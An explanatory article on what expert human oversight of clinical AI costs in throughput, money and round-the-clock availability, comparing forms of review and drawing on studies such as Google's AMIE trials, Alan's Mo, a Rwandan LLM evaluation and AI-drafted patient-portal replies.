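# What expert human oversight of clinical AI costs in scale, money and round-the-clock availability

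## What expert oversight of clinical AI is and why it is limited

Expert oversight of clinical AI means that a doctor, nurse or other qualified person checks what an AI system produces for patients and can correct or stop it. The expert may check a diagnosis, treatment plan, prescription, scan reading or reply to a patient's message. Many health services let their AI act only under this oversight. The software can hold thousands of conversations at once, at any hour, for very little money, but the person checking them cannot work at that scale, around the clock or as cheaply. The need for checking therefore often determines how large a service can grow, what it costs to run and when it is open.

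### A message at 2 a.m.

Suppose a woman writes to an AI health service at 2 a.m. because it has burned when she urinates since the evening. The AI asks about fever, back pain, pregnancy, allergies and earlier infections. By 2:10 it has drafted an answer with a probable diagnosis of bladder infection, a recommendation for a short course of an antibiotic, and a list of signs that should send her to a hospital. The service requires a doctor to approve the draft before the woman sees it, and the doctor starts work at 8 a.m. She therefore waits almost six hours for the answer, including the warning signs, unless the service sends those without review.

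Expert oversight is limited by when doctors work and by how many drafts they can review. If 300 people write during the night and a doctor arriving in the morning needs four minutes to read and approve each draft (both figures are invented), the review takes 20 hours, or two and a half working days, and the next night brings another 300 drafts. The AI could just as easily write 3,000 drafts a night, which would take 200 hours to review.

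The service can hire more doctors, including one for the night, but then money is the limit. If only two patients write between 2 and 3 a.m., each answer costs half of that doctor's hourly pay.

Services differ in the hours of cover they offer. Curai, a US online clinic, promises in *An online doctor visit AI plus real clinicians* that a clinician will review every AI-guided intake and send a care plan within 60 minutes. SteadyMD sells clinician review to other companies. Its clinicians read, edit and approve the recommendations of those companies' chatbots, and it advertises them as available around the clock, every day of the year. These are the companies' own claims, but they suggest that a service can buy night cover. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo, an assistant run by the French health and insurance company Alan. In autumn 2024, Mo answered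 patients only between 9 a.m. and 11 p.m., inside a doctors' chat service that ran from 7 a.m. to midnight, so neither Mo nor a doctor was available there overnight.

### Why health services ask for the check

The most obvious reason for expert oversight is that a wrong answer can hurt someone. An AI system may miss an emergency, recommend a drug that interacts badly with another, or fluently state something false. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists such false statements ("hallucinations") among the risks, along with bias and the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its conclusion. It describes the clinician's role as shifting from making the decision to reviewing the machine's.

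Diagnosis and treatment are also regulated work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from a Google project, starts from the fact that regulators around the world require a licensed professional to stay responsible for such decisions. In the United States, state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals (KSL, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (Toro-Tobon, 2026, *Clinician in the loop*).

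Someone also has to answer for care that goes wrong, and this responsibility has real consequences for the person who holds it. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags the same nodule as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may go through needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it takes longer, because she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she is liable for the delay if the AI was right.

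These reasons usually appear together, but they require different amounts of work. Accountability requires a named, licensed professional. Catching errors requires someone to examine the case closely enough to notice what is wrong, which uses up expert hours. Utah's supervised trials of AI that renews prescriptions illustrate the difference. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later phase of a trial the physician may approve it through a protocol set in advance, without reading that patient's case.

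Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who set four conditions for meaningful oversight. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A doctor who clicks through 300 drafts in a morning has the authority and a way to intervene but not enough time to assess each draft, so on this account her review is not meaningful oversight.

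### Five forms of oversight

Forms of expert oversight differ in when experts get involved and how many of the cases they review. The forms below are listed by how much expert time they usually take, starting with the most.

In **live supervision**, an expert watches the exchange between the AI and the patient as it happens. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used it when patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, in the days before an urgent care appointment. A specialist in internal medicine followed each chat through a shared screen, with their own camera off. The doctor was to step in if there was an immediate danger to the patient or others, the AI badly upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the same doctor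 talked with the patient to clear up any errors. Supervision therefore took a little longer than the chat itself, and a second clinician still saw the patient at the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive". It makes sense for a first trial with real patients, but it doesn't save doctors any time.

**Review before release.** The AI does its part alone, and an expert must approve the result before it reaches the patient. This rule kept the woman waiting until morning. Vedadi and colleagues built a version of AMIE that follows it and tested the system with actors as patients. The AI takes the medical history but must not give the patient any diagnosis or advice of its own. It then writes a structured case note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor can read both alongside the full transcript, edit them, and either send the message or request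 a follow-up consultation instead. Unlike live supervision, this doesn't require the doctor and patient to be present at the same time, so the doctor can work through the night's cases in one sitting.

In **review after release**, the AI's output reaches the patient at once and an expert checks it later. Alan's Mo worked this way, with a general practitioner given 15 minutes to rate each message. The doctor could hide a message, which meant taking over the conversation, or stop Mo at any point. When the chat ended, the doctor reread all of it and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. With a deadline that short, a doctor has to be on duty whenever the AI is in use. These steps may well have taken Mo's doctors more time per case than approving one finished draft would, so the ranking by expert time is only rough.

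**Selective review.** Experts check only some of the cases, chosen by risk, by the AI's own uncertainty or at random. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe an AI coach that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. A separate language model scores every conversation. Clinicians read the safety incidents first, then draw more heavily on low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of those that nothing has flagged. (Several of the authors work for the company, and the paper argues for its approach.)

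Under **escalation only**, the AI completes what it can and hands the rest to a human. Brodeur and colleagues cite the agents of the company Hippocratic AI, which handle low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis and pass a patient to a nurse when needed. Both the expert time required and patient safety depend on how often the AI hands over a case. The weakness is that if the AI makes a mistake and does not detect it, no human sees the case. Reviewing a random sample, as at Grow Therapy, gives such a case some chance of being read.

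For the woman with the bladder infection the choice of form matters a good deal.

| Form | Cases an expert looks at | What happens at 2 a.m. with no expert on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | All, for their full length | She cannot start the chat |
| Review before release | All | She chats at once and gets her answer in the morning |
| Review after release | All | She gets her answer at once and a doctor reads it in the morning; with a short review deadline, the service has to close |
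| Selective review | A chosen share | She usually gets her answer at once; if the service holds back risky cases, hers may wait |
| Escalation only | Those the AI hands over | She gets her answer at once, unless the AI hands her over; then she waits or goes to emergency care |

Services combine these forms, or move from one to another as they gain confidence in the AI. Legion Health's agreement for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, as outlined by the Utah Department of Commerce, uses three in turn. Physicians review the first 250 requests before release, the next 1,000 after release, and then a random sample each month. Escalation applies at every stage, for instance when a patient is pregnant, shows signs of suicidal thinking or asks for a human.

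Much of the literature calls all of this "human in the loop", a term too loose for counting expert hours. Brodeur and colleagues use it both for services where clinicians review the transcripts and for Hippocratic AI's handovers to nurses. Scult and colleagues use it only where people review every output. They call their own arrangement, in which people monitor overall quality and investigate flagged cases, "human on the loop".

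### Why review does not grow with the software

When experts review every case, the expert time a service needs is the number of cases multiplied by the time one review takes. In the invented example, 300 patients at four minutes each take 20 hours, so 600 would take 40 hours and 3,000 would take 200. Each review takes about the same amount of a doctor's time however large the service grows, whereas each additional AI consultation needs only a little more computing, at any hour, once the system exists.

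Better software can shorten a review. A clear summary is faster to read than a raw transcript, which is one reason Vedadi and colleagues put so much work into the doctor's screen. But as long as a person must look at each case, a review can only get so short before it stops being a real check. A service that presses its reviewers to go faster can treat more patients at lower cost with the same staff, but the reviewers give each case less attention. That attention is already at risk from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

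According to Michigan Law's account of a paper by Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, the clinicians who are supposed to oversee medical AI are often unavailable, ineffective or both. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) adds his point that health care is most rushed in poorly funded settings, which have the least room for careful oversight. A clinic with too few doctors has the most to gain from an AI that can take a history and propose a treatment, but it cannot spare a doctor to approve each proposal. Price wants regulators to judge at least some systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. The usual reply is that patients in poor settings deserve protection from bad advice as much as anyone else. Both points can be true, and which should weigh more depends on how good the AI is and how many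 of its errors the review catches.

### Checking cases and monitoring the system

The oversight described so far checks whether a single answer is right for a particular patient. A service also has to know whether the AI as a whole does what it should across thousands of patients and after each software change. Scult and colleagues treat these as separate questions and say that one cannot answer the second by checking individual conversations.

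In one of their examples, Grow Therapy's coach has an automatic safety check that pauses a conversation and displays crisis contacts when it detects serious danger. Reviewers noticed that it also did this for people who described panic-like symptoms but were not in crisis. A clinician who saw one such conversation could have corrected it, but only someone who looked across many could tell that the threshold was wrong. The company then changed the threshold for all users.

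Reading cases is only one way to monitor clinical AI. Utah's agreements require each company to file a monthly report, and the state office audits the key figures. Legion's reports must cover how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. Van de Sande and colleagues want oversight to begin when a hospital chooses a system to buy and continue until the hospital retires it.

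Full case review grows in proportion to the number of patients, while monitoring grows much more slowly, because a random sample of 500 conversations measures an error rate about as precisely in a service with a million conversations as in one with ten thousand. Very rare errors are harder to measure, since a sample of that size may contain none. This slower growth is why companies that want to expand prefer to talk about monitoring. But monitoring cannot entirely replace case review. A monthly report may prevent the next mistake, but it cannot help the woman at 2 a.m. if the AI has already given her the wrong drug.

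Monitoring also costs money, because a hospital needs staff and more software to test an AI tool and keep it working. Scientific American quotes Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asking whether AI would still be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, told an agency panel that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

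## How many patients one reviewing clinician can cover

An AI that interviews patients and drafts advice saves a doctor time only if checking the result takes less time than doing the work herself. How many more patients she can then cover depends on three numbers:

- *f* is the share of AI-handled cases that an expert reviews.
- *r*, the review time ratio, is the expert time needed to review one case, divided by the expert time needed to handle that case without AI.
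- *e* is the share of cases that still need a full human consultation after the AI has done its part.

### The throughput multiplier

Suppose a doctor needs T minutes to handle one case without AI, so that N cases take her N × T minutes. With AI, she reviews f × N cases at r × T minutes each and gives e × N patients a full consultation of T minutes. Her total becomes N × T × (f × r + e). The throughput multiplier M is the old total divided by the new one, or how many times more cases she can cover in the same hours:

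**M = 1 / (f × r + e)**

N and T cancel out, so M is the same for a village clinic and a national service.

When experts review every case, f is 1 and M is 1/(r + e). Because e cannot be negative, M cannot exceed 1/r, even if the AI is flawless and costs nothing to run. Better AI can raise this limit only by lowering r.

The table gives M for some values of r when a doctor reviews every case. In the right-hand column, one patient in 15 also needs a full consultation, so the doctor spends time on that patient twice.

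| Review time ratio r | M if no case needs a full consultation | M if 1 case in 15 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 2.73 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 6.00 |

Achieving the figure in the bottom row would transform a health service, but a doctor who normally spends 15 minutes on a consultation would have to read, judge and sign each case in 90 seconds. The full consultations also reduce M by a larger share as reviews get faster, from 10% at r = 0.6 to 40% at r = 0.1.

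In practice M will usually be lower than the formula gives, because doctors spend some of their paid hours waiting for the next case or switching between patients. The formula also counts all expert hours equally, although a senior doctor might be reviewing work that a nurse would otherwise have done.

### Review time in Google's simulation

Vedadi and colleagues measured review time in their simulation of review before release. They call their version of AMIE g-AMIE, for "guardrailed".

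Actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, as a chat with g-AMIE, with one of 20 primary care doctors, and with one of ten nurse practitioners or ten physician assistants. Most of the doctors were within five years of starting independent practice. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants work under some form of supervision by a doctor in much of the United States. Both human groups did the same job as the AI, including writing the note and the draft message, and were also barred from giving advice.

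The reviewers were another 20 primary care doctors with a median of 12 years' experience, all of whom had supervised colleagues before. They did not know whether a person or the AI had conducted the chat, and the researchers told them to work as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time primary care doctors needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. With r = 0.6 and every case reviewed, M is at most 1.67. The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3%) and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. If each of those four patients needs a full consultation, e is 0.067 and M falls to 1.5.

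In the invented service with 300 patients a night and four minutes per review, a full consultation would take six minutes and 40 seconds at r = 0.6. Without AI, the doctors would need a little over 33 hours for one night's patients. With AI, they need 20 hours for the reviews and about two more for the 20 patients who need a full consultation. This saves about 11 hours of doctors' time every night, but the service still has to pay for about 22.

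Both inputs are uncertain. The share is based on only four cases out of 60, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%, which would put M between 1.6 and 1.3. In interviews, some reviewers wanted options besides sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as calling the patient or ordering a test first. With those options, they might have accepted fewer drafts, but some follow-ups might have taken much less time than a full consultation.

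The 0.6 is even less reliable, because it compares review times from one study with consultation times from another. Vedadi and colleagues timed the reviews but had no doctors handle the same patients alone from start to finish, so they used consultation times from the earlier study, which had different doctors and scripts. They also took their medical conditions from that study, but chose ones that would make the cases harder on average. Harder cases probably take longer to review, so r might be lower for an ordinary mix of patients. The reviewers were also editing a complete clinical note. If the earlier consultation times left out note writing, the comparison overstates how long review takes relative to a full consultation.

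Other differences have the opposite effect. The earlier study had doctors type to their patients, and Brodeur and colleagues concede that text-only consultation does not match how doctors usually work. Suppose a typed consultation takes 20 minutes and its review takes 12, so that r is 0.6. If the same doctor could have handled the consultation by phone in 15 minutes, r is really 0.8, and M is 1.25 before any follow-ups. A sound estimate would need a trial that randomly assigned similar patients to AI with review or to a doctor working as usual, and timed both.

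Reviews could be made somewhat faster. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the human clinicians' notes, and many of the reviewers' edits simply shortened them. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards found editing mentally demanding, partly because they felt that the same note had to suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. They asked for bullet points in place of long paragraphs. None of the reviewers had specific training for the task, so practice might help too. But the 20 reviewers shared 180 consultations, or about nine each, and a doctor may not be able to keep up the same pace for a full shift.

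Reviewing the human clinicians' cases took slightly less time than reviewing g-AMIE's. Compared with a supervised nurse practitioner, then, the AI did not save the supervising doctor any time. What it replaced was the hours of the person who took the history. It also did that job well, since its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, against 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the younger doctors. (Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading much into the gap, because the set-up was designed around an AI and was strange to the people working in it.)

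They also argue that close supervision of the kind Alan uses for Mo makes a service depend on clinicians being available, and that letting the doctor review later "removes this bottleneck". This is only partly right, because clinicians still have to spend time reviewing. At M = 1.5, a service needs almost seven times as many doctors to treat ten times as many patients as its current doctors can see unaided.

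### Live supervision at Beth Israel

Live supervision takes additional expert time, even if review before release saves a modest amount. The clearest example is Brodeur and colleagues' study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a chat with AMIE before their appointment, and one of seven board-certified internists watched each chat live.

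No supervisor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. On three occasions a supervisor said something to the patient during the chat or at its end. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. The results are somewhat reassuring, but 100 chats are too few to rule out rare harms, and the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

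An expert followed every case, so f is 1, and every patient was also due to see a clinician, so e is 1. M is then 1/(r + 1), which is below 1 however small r is. If watching the chat and talking to the patient afterwards took as long as an ordinary appointment, M would be 0.5, and each patient would take twice the usual expert time. Even if it took only a quarter as long, M would be 0.8.

The arrangement could break even only if the chat shortened the appointment by at least as much time as the supervisor spent. Clinicians told the researchers that they spent less of the appointment gathering facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do. But some also found the transcript inefficient because it arrived outside their preparation time and made them go over the same patient more than once. Two of the project's leaders, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, acknowledge in *Exploring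 the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026) that without a controlled comparison, the results cannot quantify the benefit over the clinic's usual way of working.

The video link added work. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, so people who had only a phone could not take part. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study protocol, five because the system failed, and two because they were found to be ineligible. Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews and described the login and set-up as a major obstacle. Patients had to enter a study username and password and allow microphone access and screen sharing, and some needed real-time guidance.

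Once a chat was running, the supervisors mostly just observed. They thought AMIE was thorough and compared it to a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. They worried largely about situations that had not come up, such as the AI failing to recognise an urgent case or encouraging an anxious patient's fears. They also noticed that older patients often needed more time, because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. Under live supervision, these longer chats also take up more of the doctor's time. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, while the study's participants were younger, so supervising the clinic's ordinary patients would probably have taken longer per chat.

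### AI-drafted replies in working services

Much of the evidence from ordinary hospital work concerns replying to patients' messages, a smaller task than a consultation. Patients write through an online portal, the hospital's record system drafts a reply with AI, and a clinician edits the draft or writes a new one. The system logs how long this takes, so researchers can compare the times without setting up a simulation.

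*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians saw each message with a draft reply by OpenAI's GPT-4 and could start from the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those replies they kept less than a tenth of its wording.

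When clinicians kept more than that, the median reply took 153 seconds, compared with 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. A difference that small could easily be chance, but taken at face value it gives an r of 0.97 and an M of 1.03. When they started from the draft but discarded most of it, the median was 171 seconds, for an M of 0.92.

Extra reading cancelled out the time that drafts saved in writing. Clinicians who made real use of a draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, 14 fewer than those who started from a blank page. But they spent 53 seconds reading before they began to write, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from scratch.

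The time for replies written from a blank page may include some seconds spent rejecting the AI draft, since those clinicians had it on their screen too. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, presumably when it looked good, which should have biased the comparison in the AI's favour. The replies based on drafts were longer, however, with a median of 54 words against 34, and patients may value the extra explanation.

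Researchers at New York University found that AI-drafted replies to patient messages saved clinicians a little time. They followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, a period in which NYU's Stern School of Business counts more than 55,000 patient messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message, and a 7% saving gives an M of about 1.08. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts. If the 7% applies only where they used one, the saving across all replies is closer to 1.4%, and reading the rejected drafts may well cancel that out. The system also drafted answers to every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so it gave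 clinicians text to look at where they would have written nothing.

Tai-Seale and colleagues had a control group, which makes their comparison more reliable. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that they examined 10,679 replies by primary care physicians, some with access to GPT-4 drafts and some without. Physicians with access spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it, and the measured time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their load, which may matter for burnout but doesn't let them answer more patients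 in a day.

So these services show a small saving at best, well short of the 40% in Google's simulation. This is probably because the clinician still has to read the patient's question and decide on an answer, so the draft saves her from typing a few dozen words at most. A medical interview, by contrast, takes much longer to conduct than to read in summary. If this is right, AI with full review will save the most expert time in work that is slow to do and quick to check, and very little in work that consists mostly of understanding the case.

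The timings are also dated, because GPT-4 wrote the drafts in the Dutch hospital and in Tai-Seale's study. Drafts from newer or better-adapted models should need less correction. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested this in 2026 with more than 610,000 portal messages. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that their best models reduced the expected editing work by 25% to 26%, an estimate based on comparing drafts with physicians' own replies. The researchers have yet to measure actual editing time (Patient Care Online, 2026).

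Even a saving of that size would change M only slightly. Dutch clinicians spent 53 seconds reading and then 74 seconds writing. Cutting only the writing time by a quarter would save about 18 seconds and bring M to roughly 1.17.

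## Why review comes to dominate the cost of an AI service

Review uses up money as well as doctors' hours. The average cost of one AI-handled case is

**C = a + f × w × t + F / N**

Here *a* is what the service pays for the AI's work on a case, *w* is the reviewer's pay per minute, and *t* is the number of minutes a review takes. As in the throughput multiplier, *f* is the share of cases that an expert reviews. *F* is the yearly cost of validating and monitoring the system, and *N* is the number of cases a year. Full consultations that follow the AI's work cost extra.

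Cheaper AI reduces *a*, and more patients reduce F/N. Neither changes f × w × t, the cost of review.

Suppose a doctor costs her employer $120 an hour, or $2 a minute, and spends four minutes reviewing each case. Each review then costs $8. If the AI costs $2 per case, the total is $10. If the price of the AI falls a hundredfold, to two cents, the total falls to $8.02. That saves about a fifth, and making the AI free would save only another two cents. One company in Utah charges $4 per case to renew prescriptions, which would pay for two minutes of this doctor's time and leave nothing for the company's other costs.

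### The Rwandan estimate

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives real prices for both the AI and the experts. The researchers asked 101 community health workers, who have limited training and provide basic care in Rwandan villages, to record questions about typical patients. The workers sent in 7,143 questions over three weeks, and local nurses accepted 5,609 of them as complete and clear enough to answer. General practitioners and senior nurses answered most of these, and so did five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash.

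Six senior doctors then rated the answers in a random sample of 524 question-answer pairs on 11 scales, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information and possible harm. All five models scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, but the researchers did not test whether patients would have fared better. The raters seem to have liked the models' longer, more structured answers, and they marked down the clinicians' brief ones for leaving things out.

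Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, or about 250 a year, they would ask 15 million questions a year. The right-hand column below shows each price multiplied by that number.

| What the researchers paid for | Price per question | Cost of 15 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a general practitioner | $5.43 | $81.5 million |
| Answer from a senior nurse | $3.80 | $57 million |
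| Answer from a language model, in English | $0.0035 | $52,500 |
| Answer from a language model, in Kinyarwanda | $0.0044 | $66,000 |
| Expert assessment | $9.17 | $137.6 million |

Rutunda and colleagues assumed that routine checking would cost a tenth of what they had paid their raters, or about 92 cents per question. That comes to about $13.8 million a year, which they report as "over US$13 million". The model's answers in English would cost $52,500, so review would make up 99.6% of the combined cost.

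The reviewed AI would still cost about a sixth as much as having general practitioners answer every question. But this assumes that a check costs a tenth of the raters' $9.17 fee, a fraction the researchers chose for illustration and did not measure. If a check cost the full fee, reviewing the AI's answers would cost more than paying general practitioners to write their own. The reviewed AI would cost the same as general practitioners if a check cost 59% of the fee, and the same as nurses if it cost 41%.

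The $9.17 fee may be far too high for routine work. The researchers suspect that they overpaid the clinicians who wrote answers, because consultants charge a premium, and they may have overpaid the raters too. The fee also seems to have covered six answers to the same question, one from each model and one from a clinician, each scored on 11 scales. A doctor who only has to approve or correct one answer should be much faster, though she would be responsible for the patient and might look up details that a rater would let pass.

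The estimate also assumes that each case involves one question and one answer. Real cases often need several exchanges, which would lengthen the review and raise the cost of running the model. The $0.0035 covers only the computing for the text, not speech recognition, translation or technical staff. Still, even if the AI cost 100 times as much, it would cost $5.25 million a year, well below the cost of review.

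Rwanda would have to find the reviewers as well as the money. At one minute per answer, reviewing 15 million answers would take 250,000 hours a year, or the full working time of about 140 doctors. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is unsustainable as long-term oversight and call for automated methods. Their conclusion follows if someone has to check every answer, but the argument is weaker against checking a sample.

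### When the AI itself is expensive

The cost of running the AI isn't always negligible. In *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated what the University of Michigan's health system would pay if it switched its AI billing work to commercial language models. They put the cost of using GPT-4.1 at $4.6 million a year. Each request would cost less than a cent, but the largest task would require about 1,000 separate classifications for each of some 2,200 notes a day. A much cheaper model from the same company would reduce the total to $115,000 a year, although the researchers did not test whether it was accurate enough.

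Where wages are low, even a modest AI bill takes up much of the saving. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool that three hospitals in Taiwan used to draft the notes nurses pass on at the end of a shift. Each month it cost $1,871 to $2,464 to run and saved nursing time worth $4,740 to $9,810, at $10 an hour. The running cost was therefore between a fifth and a half of the saving. The hospitals' spending on nursing would also fall only if they cut overtime or staff.

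AI systems that call several models and tools for one task may push bills up again, but a hospital has many ways to bring them down. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which putting 50 questions about a clinical record into one request, instead of sending them separately, cut the cost by a factor of up to 17. A doctor would have to finish a four-minute review in about 14 seconds to cut its cost by the same factor.

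### What validation and monitoring cost

A service has to pay for validation and monitoring even if a doctor approves every case, because she cannot see every failure. KFF Health News' January 2025 investigation *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. Its predictions became 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, and hospital staff discovered this only in a routine technical check.

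Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of this decline, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation. Some patients may have gone through chemotherapy they would otherwise have refused. More careful case review would not have helped, because doctors had nothing to review when the tool gave no prompt. Parikh believes that several other medical algorithms weakened in the same period and that many institutions do not routinely check theirs.

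At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. That is a long time for a hospital to wait, but the audit takes little labour compared with reviewing every case. The hypothetical service with 300 patients a night would need 115 hours of review in less than six nights. The hospital does, however, have to repeat the audit when the software, the patients or its data change.

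*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of costs for Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to medical visits and updates the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, employs lead author Aaryan Shah and several co-authors. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, studying 823 cases and writing criteria for a good record of each visit. The team then used the criteria to score about 57,000 notes from seven versions of the software.

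All the computing cost about $25,000. The researchers put the clinicians' work at $29.50 for each set of criteria, which took 17.7 minutes on average. This implies pay of $100 an hour and a total of about $92,000, so experts account for most of the cost of validation too. But their work on Hyperscribe can be reused. Testing another version against the same criteria costs about $3,600 in computing, however many patients the tool serves. A doctor who approves treatments one patient at a time has to spend more time on each new patient.

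Few dollar figures exist for what hospitals spend on monitoring. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, found no estimate from one hospital that another could use. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of implementing the system and 57% the cost of running it. Many published claims that AI saves money therefore leave out some of the costs.

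The closest thing to a spending figure comes from a late-2025 survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety (Advisory Board, 2025). This is a share of one budget line, so we can't tell from it how much hospitals spend or whether that is enough.

Spending too little on review also causes problems. Wang and Wang describe a documentation tool at UW Health in Wisconsin, where the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff noticed because they were monitoring the tool. A dashboard alone would have shown the drop, but to fix it, staff had to redesign the template and retrain its users.

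The 20% rise in the cost of care that Nigam Shah asked about was hypothetical, and too few hospitals publish full costs for anyone to say how close the real figure is. Experts told KFF Health News that AI could monitor other AI, with a human specialist watching both, but they acknowledged that this would also cost more, and Shah asked, "How many more people are we going to need?" Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes such a system for radiology, where most AI tools in use still lack robust monitoring.

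### Why fixed costs hit small hospitals hardest

Suppose validating and monitoring a system costs $200,000 a year, and each case still needs $8 of review and two cents of AI. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Cases a year | Fixed cost per case | Review per case | Total per case | Review as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200.00 | $8.00 | $208.02 | 4% |
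| 10,000 | $20.00 | $8.00 | $28.02 | 29% |
| 100,000 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $10.02 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $8.00 | $8.22 | 97% |

Review costs more than the fixed cost once a service handles more than 25,000 cases a year, and further growth cannot bring the total cost per case below $8.02. A small hospital would therefore save most by sharing the work of validation, and a national service by reviewing faster or reviewing fewer cases.

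In practice, fixed costs grow a little with size, since a large service has more sites, more kinds of patients and more staff to train. Natarajan and colleagues cite an academic health system that gave an AI documentation tool to more than 2,400 clinicians and needed ten people to install it, train users and solve problems. Burns and colleagues put the payroll cost of a technical specialist at more than $100,000 a year. At that rate, the team would cost a little over $400 per clinician a year, while a hospital with 50 clinicians that hired only one such person would pay $2,000 per clinician.

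Small hospitals seem to respond by monitoring less. In the Black Book survey, they set aside a median of 2.3% of the IT quality or safety budget for AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. Their budgets are also smaller, so the gap in dollars must be even wider, although checking a given tool properly takes about as much work at both.

ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, found a similar pattern in a 2024 survey of hospitals that use predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating. Among small hospitals, 53% monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, compared with 65% of large ones. The gap was wider between independent hospitals (38%) and members of a hospital group (62%). A group can test a model once and use the result at every member hospital, which may explain part of the difference.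 The hospitals reported on their own monitoring, and the survey did not cover how thorough it was.

Money probably matters too. *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on an analysis of 2,425 US hospitals. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to check their models for bias, as were those that belonged to a health system and those that could develop their own models.

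Part of this burden arises because each hospital has to work out its own method. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that there is no standard for evaluating or monitoring an algorithm once it is in use. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) calls for shared guidelines on assessment. These would spare small hospitals some of the work, but each would still have to check how a tool performs on its own patients, because even a change of laboratory provider can make an algorithm less accurate.

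## How required review ends round-the-clock service

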